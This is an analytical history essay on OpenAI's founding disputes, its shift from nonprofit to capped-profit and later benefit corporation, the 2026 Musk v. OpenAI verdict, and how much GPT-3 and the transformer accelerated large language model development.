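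On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

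OpenAI published these emails to defend itself in court, and its summary of Musk's demands leaves out his promise that his control would shrink. But his own words confirm that he wanted control at the start, and the reply shows that his partners refused for that reason. OpenAI says they had "come close" to accepting. The leaders considered at least five ways to fund what they wanted to build.

| Option | Who favoured it | What happened |
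|---|---|---|
| Live on donations | Brockman, who wanted to "try our best" | Donors were willing, but investors were much more so |
| A company that Musk controlled at first | Musk | Sutskever and Brockman refused in September 2017 |
| Join Tesla, Musk's car company | Musk | The staff did not want to work there |
| Sell digital tokens to the public | Nobody for long | Musk said it would destroy OpenAI's credibility |
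| A company under the nonprofit's control | Altman | OpenAI announced it in March 2019 |

Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that raising even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Three months later OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board remained in charge. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

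Microsoft could easily have said no. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told jurors that most people at the company were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims. But Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google. In a June 2019 email, made public in an antitrust case against Google, Scott had told his chief executive that he was very worried about how far ahead Google was. So Microsoft would probably have spent more on AI anyway. It's much less clear that it would have built huge computers for training language models in 2019 and 2020 if OpenAI had not asked for them.

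### Whether a nonprofit could have lasted

Altman and Musk agreed at the trial that AI would need enormous amounts of money. Both sides' documents support this, but they don't show that OpenAI had to change its structure when it did. In December 2018, nine days before Musk's "billions per year" email, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years even if it grew aggressively, so the nonprofit could have kept going until about the end of 2020. Donations might well have paid for the language models of 2019, which were cheap by later standards.

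Donations would not have paid for OpenAI's later work. Altman has said that training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, which is about three-quarters of everything the nonprofit had raised from donors. Brockman had already written in January 2018 that the people he talked to had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". Someone who believes that a lab may soon build the most valuable technology in history has an obvious reason to invest rather than donate.

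There were other sources of money. The biggest foundations give away billions of dollars a year, and governments have built particle accelerators that cost billions. Karan Girotra of Cornell Tech told O'Brien that nonprofit money can build big things, but that AI was a risky investment in OpenAI's early years. Brockman had put a government project third in his plan for OpenAI, after the nonprofit and the company, with two question marks for the date. In September 2016, while OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Microsoft also offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included OpenAI's input on what Microsoft deployed in its cloud.

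A nonprofit could have survived if it had not tried to build the most advanced models. The Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, is still a nonprofit and publishes its models in full, but they are much smaller and weaker than the leading companies' models. Sutskever thought OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, and Musk thought a lab that trailed Google would be irrelevant. Given those beliefs, OpenAI could not have remained a pure nonprofit much beyond 2020 without a donor willing to give billions and ask for nothing in return. Musk had the money, or soon would, but he wanted control.

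That leaves considerable choice about what kind of company to become. The market did not require the cap on profits or the board's power over investors, and OpenAI later loosened both. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit) and dropped the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The need for capital explains why OpenAI took on investors, but not why it gave up each limit on them.

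### What the court decided in May 2026

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had turned a charity he had funded into a business for their own benefit. He asked for up to $134 billion and for the removal of both men. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, the jurors first had to decide whether the legal time limit barred the claims that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. They answered yes for both,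 and the instructions on the verdict form were to stop there. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021.

The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts came with binding conditions, whether OpenAI broke them, or whether anyone got rich unlawfully. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge had found the evidence about conditions unclear before the trial. The judge let the claim go ahead so that the trial could settle it. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, the trial lawyer Ray Seilie says the case left open the central question of how freely a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. People are wrong to cite the outcome as proof that OpenAI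 either kept its founding promise or broke it and got away with it.

Musk said at once that he would appeal, but he had not yet filed one when The Decoder published *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), though the headline suggests he had. A party normally can't appeal until the whole case is over, and Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still before the same judge. On 19 May his lawyers asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. In July she appointed another federal judge to mediate. Mondaq's commentary, written after 10 August, found that she had not entered that judgment and that Musk had filed no notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), from late November, still reports only that Musk said he would appeal. His company xAI is appealing against OpenAI in a different lawsuit,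 which MLex covers in *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### The argument that AI will "happen anyway"

Altman's email of May 2015 contains most of an argument that many people have since used for starting or joining an AI company. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. It matters who builds it.
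3. Our joining in will not bring it much closer.
4. We would do it better than whoever would otherwise get there first.

There was good evidence in 2015 that AI research would continue without OpenAI, since Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all funding it. But Altman asked only whether humanity could be stopped from building AI. Even if it couldn't, AI could still have been forty years away. The founders tended to think it was close. Musk wrote in February 2016 that the chance of DeepMind succeeding within two or three years was probably above 10%. Sutskever predicted in July 2017 that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and an AI would prove a long-standing theorem, but neither had happened by 2020.

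Overestimating how fast AI would advance made starting a lab look more urgent than alternatives such as regulation. In June 2015 Altman and Musk were preparing a public letter about regulation, and Altman advised holding it back until the new lab was under way. If they had thought they had twenty years, they might have sent the letter first. The belief that AI is coming soon can also help make itself true, because each group that acts on it adds money and researchers, which gives the next group a better reason to believe it.

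The founders had less evidence that it mattered who built AI, or at least that Google was the wrong company. Musk objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but DeepMind's founders also worried about AGI and had made Google accept an ethics board. If competition pushes every company towards the same behaviour, as Dafoe's theory predicts, replacing one with another changes little. Altman testified that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". The quarrel of 2017 suggests that he and his colleagues were sincere, because they gave up their largest donor over the same point. It also suggests that OpenAI, which was founded to keep power from being concentrated, faced that problem internally in less than two years.

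The claim that OpenAI would not hasten AI looks fairly sound for its first three years. Most of its researchers would have been doing similar work elsewhere, and all the donations it ever raised came to less than half of DeepMind's loss in 2017 alone. But OpenAI was trying to speed up a technology it considered dangerous. Musk wanted "a high sense of urgency" and something significant within nine months. In early 2016 Sutskever believed that top people supplied the missing ideas, in which case gathering them in one building with a mission should have brought AGI closer. By 2017 he believed that hardware was the limit, and wanted OpenAI to buy as much of it as possible. Whether OpenAI succeeded in speeding up AI after 2019 depends on its bet on very large language models.

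The founders' record on doing it better is mixed. They refused to let one man own the company, and they drew up rules for withholding dangerous technology before they had built any. OpenAI's name and launch suggested a commitment to sharing research, but the founders privately treated that as temporary. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". They may have been right about the danger, but a founding promise that many outsiders took as the main difference between OpenAI and Google was partly a way to hire people.

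### Replaceable for pace but not for direction

Anyone who accepts all four premises has to believe that without OpenAI, others would have built AI about as soon but not as well. Those beliefs are hard to reconcile, because the traits that might make a lab more responsible, such as taking AGI seriously when most experts thought it was fantasy, also make it faster. A lab that wants to influence how AI turns out also usually has to be among the leaders, so it has to move quickly. Meeting Sutskever's demand for the best results each year, for example, required speed.

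The best reply is that the timing of AI systems has different causes from the way they are owned, governed and released. Cheap chips and published methods lead every lab to build similar systems at similar times, but no comparable pressure leads them to adopt the same owners, charters or release rules. A lab that finishes only weeks before its rival can therefore have little effect on when a system arrives and still affect who controls it and how it is released.

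The reply works only if the race is close, and a close race gives the winner very little time to be careful. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 20% if the existing leader builds AGI first and 10% if the newcomer does, and that the newcomer has a 30% chance of winning. Its entry reduces the overall risk from 20% to 17%. But if the added competition rushed both labs enough to raise the risk by more than three percentage points whoever won, the newcomer would have made things worse by entering, even though it was the safer lab. So it wasn't enough for OpenAI's founders to build a safer lab. They also needed a fair chance of winning, and by the end of 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant, without dramatic changes, at "0%. Not 1%."

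Philosophers discussed this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover distinguishes this excuse from a similar one, that a single person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. The villagers end up just as hungry if each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, though no villager can notice what any one bandit did. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

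The same reasoning applies to AI labs. If ten labs each bring AGI forward by a month, each can say that its month is negligible, but together they bring it forward by ten months.

The excuse that someone else would do the same work is harder to answer, because refusing may save nobody. Glover accepts that the excuse can sometimes be right, but thinks people who use it overlook side effects, including the example they set for others. OpenAI's entry had side effects of this kind. It bid up researchers' pay, gave Google's scientists a reason to fear being overtaken, and made AGI a respectable goal for a company.

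Altman's claim was also stronger than the scientist's, since he thought the replacement would be worse. His position is closer to that of George, a chemist in a 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George hates chemical weapons, but an older colleague urges him to take a job in a weapons laboratory because the other candidate would pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should take the job, because he will work slowly. OpenAI, however, proposed to develop AI itself and work as hard as it could. That can still be defensible if who owns the finished technology matters more than when it arrives, but OpenAI's case lacks the promise of slower work that makes George's persuasive.

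### People who feared AI and the labs they helped to start

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky, an American writer, has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a man who wants OpenAI shut down, so the ranking deserves little weight, but the influence was real. According to a comment under *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk and Altman both read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book about AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and both met him in 2015. Altman recommended the book on his blog three months before he emailed Musk.

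In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million, more than a fifth of the total the nonprofit raised. The grant can't have caused the founding, which happened over a year earlier, and Brockman reported that donors were willing to give, so somebody else might have provided the money. The grant's larger effect was probably to make OpenAI respectable among people who would otherwise have criticized it.

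Some members of the same community have since asked, with much anguish, how much time the world had lost because of them. In a 2023 online argument, participants guessed, without calculating, how much sooner AGI would come, and their answers ranged from 6–48 months to more than a decade. One participant expected about five years, while another thought there was only about a 3% chance that the community had sped things up by more than ten.

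The case that OpenAI's founding brought AGI forward by many years is that labs with a vision of AGI made it normal to spend millions of dollars on general-purpose models, which a sensible company would have considered silly. The case for a smaller effect resembles Dafoe's argument about cheap computing. Video game sales would have kept funding better graphics cards until some lab got a striking result from a large network and took it to investors. That lab would have had cheaper hardware than OpenAI had, and could have caught up quickly. On this view, a ten-year head start might bring AGI forward by less than four years. The estimates differ mainly over how much of AI's progress came from ideas that had to be developed in sequence, because cheap hardware can't make up as easily for the years those ideas take.

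An earlier start might also have made AI safer, or at least its builders more worried. One writer in that community has imagined a history without Yudkowsky's influence and without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In this history, Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models as a dull business product for handling customer complaints and purchasing. Nobody calls the models general or spends much on training them to follow human preferences. Investment grows slowly, so the models of 2025 have only about as much computing power behind them as GPT-3.5, the model on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. Then the companies notice that bigger models work better and spend billions of dollars on the chips of 2027. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with the pace some forecasters expect in our world. By then the models run much of the economy, and the companies have treated each failure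 as a bug to patch.

The writer says the story is not evidence. It also breaks the rule of changing as little as possible. It removes three companies and a school of thought, and adds a fictional deal that spreads the machinery for making advanced chips to several more firms, which lets the hardware catch up. A critic replied that the idea of thinking machines was already everywhere in the culture, through science fiction, the Turing test and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He guessed that without the people worried about AI, the field would be only six months to a year behind by now, with less attention to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

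The story is still a useful warning against assuming that a slower start would have been safer. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI in particular, because even without OpenAI, Google would still have owned DeepMind, whose founders had been worrying about AGI since 2010.

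## GPT-3 and the bet on scale, 2017–2022

The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, came from eight researchers, most of them at Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translating between languages.

The best translation programs of the time were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, so it can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. A transformer instead uses a step called self-attention. In each layer, it calculates how relevant every word is to every other word, then adds information from the relevant words to its representation of each one. During training it can do this for all the words at once, which suits graphics chips because they perform thousands of calculations in parallel.

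The transformer beat the previous best English-to-German system by more than two points on BLEU, the standard score for translation, and took much less time to train. Anyone could copy it from the paper that introduced it, and OpenAI released its first transformer language model, GPT, within a year of that paper. By 2019, the transformer was the leading approach to many language tasks, according to *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019).

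### What a scaling law predicts

Developers break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They all worked at OpenAI, and Kaplan was also a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. They found that the loss followed a simple formula over a huge range of sizes:

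*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is the training compute, assuming developers divide it well between a larger model and more data. *C*₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The formula is a power law, in which multiplying the compute by ten always reduces the loss by the same proportion, in this case 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters and the amount of data, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. The shape of the network made little difference to the loss.

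The law was valuable because it let a lab estimate the result of an expensive training run from cheap ones. The returns themselves look poor at first. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in compute, from 36 to 3,600 petaflop-days, reduces the loss from about 2.2 to 1.8 and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from 11% to 17%. Kaplan and colleagues also advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model five times larger and only twice as much data.

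Nobody had derived the law from theory, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats such laws as local empirical models that may not hold outside the tested range. Kaplan and colleagues knew theirs had to fail somewhere, because at large enough scales it contradicted their own law for data. They estimated that it would break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days, but thought this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

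### Why OpenAI spent so much on one model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion), or 3,600 petaflop-days. That is within the range where Kaplan and colleagues thought their scaling law might already have broken down.

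A lower loss didn't guarantee a more useful model either. Researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI wanted a model that could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Its 2019 model, GPT-2, was bad at this. It answered only 4% of the questions correctly on one test of general knowledge, and it was more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system on a test of conversation. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test whether the ability to learn from a prompt would improve strongly with size. They thought it might, because this ability requires a model to absorb many skills.

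GPT-3 scored 85 on the conversation test, compared with 55 for GPT-2, and beat the best fine-tuned systems on one trivia test. It remained weak on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from increasing the size of the model and its training data.

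In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that the total with experiments and failed attempts was $49 million (90% interval $15–130 million). The $49 million is more than a third of everything OpenAI's nonprofit had ever raised from donors, so OpenAI could hardly have made this bet without Microsoft. Google or DeepMind could easily have found the money.

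OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3 and could have stopped at the second largest, which was cheaper to train and had 13 billion parameters, slightly fewer than a model Microsoft had already announced. That would have been a normal decision for a lab in 2020. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, scaling up had gone from a gamble to routine engineering. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

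### Whether scaling was a multiple discovery

More than two years before OpenAI published its own power laws, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found that a network's error fell as a power of the amount of training data. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about fifty years of graphics-chip time to train networks on larger and larger portions of the available data. The pattern held for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Two quite different recurrent designs for predicting the next word had almost exactly the same exponent, about 0.066. The researchers concluded that computing had to keep growing and that their curves could help companies plan how much to buy.

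In September 2019 academic researchers published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which also related error to both model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that its formula was similar to theirs and named the Baidu study among the closest earlier work. By Merton's standard, the scaling law was a multiple discovery.

The groups weren't fully independent, though. Dario Amodei, who helped guide the work of Kaplan and colleagues, had worked at Baidu, and Hestness and colleagues cite his speech-recognition paper from Baidu as an earlier example of power-law improvement. Two of the Baidu researchers, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, moved to Google and helped write the paper on T5, the company's largest language model of 2019. So before GPT-3 appeared, Google already employed people who had measured scaling laws.

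GPT-3 itself is harder to call a multiple discovery. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a "gold rush" towards larger language models after the success of Google's BERT in 2018, and Brown and colleagues list most of the models that followed.

| Model | Organisation | Published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.1 billion |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.3 billion |
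| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

The largest model grew about elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. At that rate, someone would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021, eight or nine months after OpenAI did. But this trend already includes OpenAI's influence, since Nvidia based Megatron on GPT-2, and growth might have been slower without OpenAI.

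Parameter counts also exaggerate OpenAI's lead. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters. According to the database Cottier consulted, training it had already taken about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third as much compute as GPT-3, though Google had built it only for conversation.

### Cottier's estimate of the difference GPT-3 made

Cottier's case study is the most careful attempt to estimate how much later a model like GPT-3 would have appeared if OpenAI had not built it. He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every token), learned by predicting text in sequence, and was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. Besides GPT-3, he found nine such models from before May 2022, built by companies in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel.

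The first comparable model after GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and performed better. DeepMind finished training it in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but didn't reveal it for another year. The South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, about a year after GPT-3. Meta made OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 directly, available to researchers 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. By then, more efficient chips had helped bring the cost of the final training run down to about $1.7 million.

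DeepMind published Gopher about a year and a half after OpenAI published GPT-3. The gap between the models' completion dates may have been shorter. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019, in which case DeepMind completed Gopher fourteen months later.

Most organisations that wanted a GPT-3-like model lacked the chips or the engineers. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google had enough of both and lacked only the insight that such models would be so useful and improve so predictably with size. His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1–18 months.

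He asked people who had worked on such models. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale. She thought Google had the resources to get there before OpenAI but didn't know whether it would have been a priority. She found GPT-3 impressive as engineering rather than surprising. An unnamed researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had probably led other labs to scale up about a year earlier than they otherwise would have, because it hadn't been obvious to everyone that scale was the main ingredient.

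Cottier doubts that anyone else was about to produce a model like GPT-3. Nobody announced one for a year, although Meta's project to build one took only 78 days, including 33 days of training. The other developers therefore probably started after seeing GPT-3. Cottier thinks it is less than 50% likely that a rival was close to publishing and then held its model back to improve it, because such improvements would probably have taken under six months and no such model appeared in that time.

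He also mentions contrary evidence. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper for months and been very nervous that someone else would publish first. This shows that OpenAI's staff thought others could do the same work, but they couldn't see what their rivals were doing.

### Testing the estimate

Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than people would have expected from the growth in training compute, with a 90% interval of 5–17 months. The estimate is a weighted average of the results from three methods.

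| Method | How early GPT-3 came | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | About 25 months | 30% |
| Upper range of the same trend | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% |

The methods' estimates differ by a factor of twelve. The interval of 5–17 months excludes the central estimates of two methods that together have 80% of the weight. Averaging narrows an interval if the errors are independent, but the first two methods use the same data, and Cottier admits that the interval should probably be wider.

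The trend lines are weak evidence. For the first method, Cottier extended lines on a chart by eye, some of them based on few points, and got answers from 9 to 75 months depending on which models he included. The second method is more relevant because the largest training runs usually lie well above the average, and it suggests that GPT-3 was barely ahead of schedule.

Cottier reached the six-month estimate by starting from the 11-month estimate and reducing it, mainly because Turc wasn't surprised by GPT-3 and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. Both estimates also draw on the unnamed researcher's remark, so their rough agreement isn't independent support. None of the three people Cottier quotes could describe the full plans of both Google and DeepMind, and he says he knows almost nothing about those plans himself.

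A more serious problem is that he treats two different quantities as the same. He estimates that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, and he says the same estimate, again with an interval of 1–18 months, applies to how long the world would have waited for another organisation to discover either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities if OpenAI hadn't published its papers. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3's publication, so if GPT-3 sped that work up by six months, DeepMind would have taken thirteen months without it. Taken literally, a wait of six months would mean that DeepMind or someone else would have got there sooner without OpenAI's example than with it.

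The two figures could be reconciled if DeepMind could have trained a model only as good as GPT-3 some months before Gopher, or if another lab would have been faster. Adding the speed-up to the observed lag seems more natural, and gives a counterfactual delay of about 13 months, or 8 to 25 months across Cottier's full interval. The public would probably have waited longer, given how long DeepMind kept Gopher private.

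Irving's statement is the most useful evidence here because it describes what a rival was doing before GPT-3 appeared. If DeepMind was already training larger language models in late 2019, a delay of many years is unlikely. But the statement doesn't give their planned size, and a 20-billion-parameter model would have been a very different project from Gopher. Irving had also come to DeepMind from OpenAI, so the evidence applies best to a world in which OpenAI existed but didn't train or publish GPT-3. Without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-2 for Nvidia to copy, and some of the people who pushed other labs towards scale might have spent those years on something else.

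### The case for giving OpenAI more credit

Gwern Branwen, an independent American writer, gave OpenAI much more credit in his 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks become more intelligent as they grow. He argued that OpenAI was betting, like a start-up, on an idea its rivals didn't believe. He thought Google Brain and DeepMind could both have afforded GPT-3 and that only their beliefs held them back. In his view, Google Brain was too concerned with practical results to spend heavily on such speculation, while DeepMind expected general intelligence to require many separate parts that researchers would have to work out one by one.

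Cottier agrees that Google and DeepMind lacked an insight rather than money, so the disagreement is mainly about how long they would have taken to reach it. A company can buy chips within months, but researchers may defend a mistaken view of intelligence for decades. DeepMind's leaders had dismissed OpenAI's approach as brute force.

Baidu's history supports Branwen's view. Its researchers published power laws for language models in 2017, and the company had plenty of money and a strong interest in language. Yet it didn't announce a GPT-3-like model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, until December 2021. Knowing the power laws evidently wasn't enough to make a company act on them. However, Baidu's 2017 models were recurrent networks, and its researchers reasonably concluded that better results would require far more data.

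The models of 2019 are the main evidence against a very long delay. Within six months, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each built what was then the largest language model. They only had to notice that the previous model had improved when it grew, without believing that scale leads to general intelligence. Continuing to build larger models would have brought them to GPT-3's size within a year or two, though they might have fine-tuned those models for search or translation and never tested them on unfamiliar tasks. Branwen also couldn't have known in 2020 that DeepMind was training Gopher, because DeepMind kept it secret.

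If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, the most likely delay seems to be one to two years, and probably somewhat longer if OpenAI had never existed. Cottier's estimate of six months is possible but looks too short. A five-year delay seems implausible because every other company would have had to stop enlarging its models at about 17 billion parameters, even though the next step was cheap.

### How GPT-3 changed the kind of AI that companies built

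In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an interface on its own servers, without releasing the model. The GPT-3 paper had attracted little public attention, and OpenAI had deliberately written it to avoid hype. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak for more than six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July, when early users posted examples of the model writing working code. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that accelerated similar projects, so OpenAI's decision to let outsiders try the model may have influenced its competitors as much as the research did.

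DeepMind would probably have handled a model like GPT-3 differently. It kept Gopher secret for a year and didn't let the public use it. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld the model itself to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without further alignment work. If DeepMind had built a model like GPT-3 first, programmers might have had no such model to experiment with until 2022. OpenAI was unusual in selling access so early, but not in keeping control of its model, since none of the nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B was widely available to download.

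OpenAI's research also led other labs to make their models too large. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and in October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion. Kaplan and colleagues had thought that a model eight times larger needed only five times as much data to avoid overfitting, and less when compute was the limit, whereas the Baidu figures imply about twenty times as much. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but outperformed Gopher with the same compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

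Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error partly to the small size of their experiments. Cottier calculates that a model equal to GPT-3 would have cost about a third as much under Hoffmann's rule. If other labs had started from Baidu's results, they might have avoided some of this waste, but they would have had less reason to attempt a model as large as GPT-3.

### Google's decision to publish the transformer

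In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the measured improvement in methods for training language models to Chinchilla and the transformer. Earlier researchers had estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

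The researchers first removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer, such as its method of representing word order, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, multiplied to 21.7 times, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9 times.

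They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, and here the gap increased with scale. To reach an easy target the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves gives a gap of about 77 times for the training runs of 2017. For those of 2023, the estimated gains are as follows:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute needed |
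|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 times |
| Using Hoffmann's balance of size and data | 3.7 times |
| All the smaller improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer contributes 72% of the total and Hoffmann's rule most of the rest. But these figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a small error in a curve's slope becomes large when the curve is extended that far. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The earlier estimate was also 6.5 times as large as this total. Gundlach and colleagues think better data and other improvements they didn't measure might explain the difference.

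Their result conflicts with a conclusion from Baidu, where Hestness and colleagues had found that a better design lowers the error without changing how fast it falls as the data grows. They therefore suggested testing new designs on small datasets, but the language designs they compared were all recurrent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about transformers, a company testing them on a small scale in 2017 would have seen only a fraction of their eventual advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has helped more at large scales. It models an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them.

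This makes OpenAI's contribution harder to separate from Google's. The transformer became so valuable because companies later trained very large models, and GPT-3 would have been unaffordable with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a field restricted to LSTMs would have needed about three extra years of growth to close a 77-fold gap, and about four to close a 352-fold one.

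Three or four years is probably the upper limit on the delay if Google had kept the transformer secret, because other researchers were working on the same problem. Attention dated from 2014, when researchers in Montreal added it to a recurrent translation program. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system that used a different kind of network but also dispensed with recurrence, so during training it could process all the words of a sentence at once instead of one by one. Somebody else would probably have found a design similar to the transformer within a year or two.

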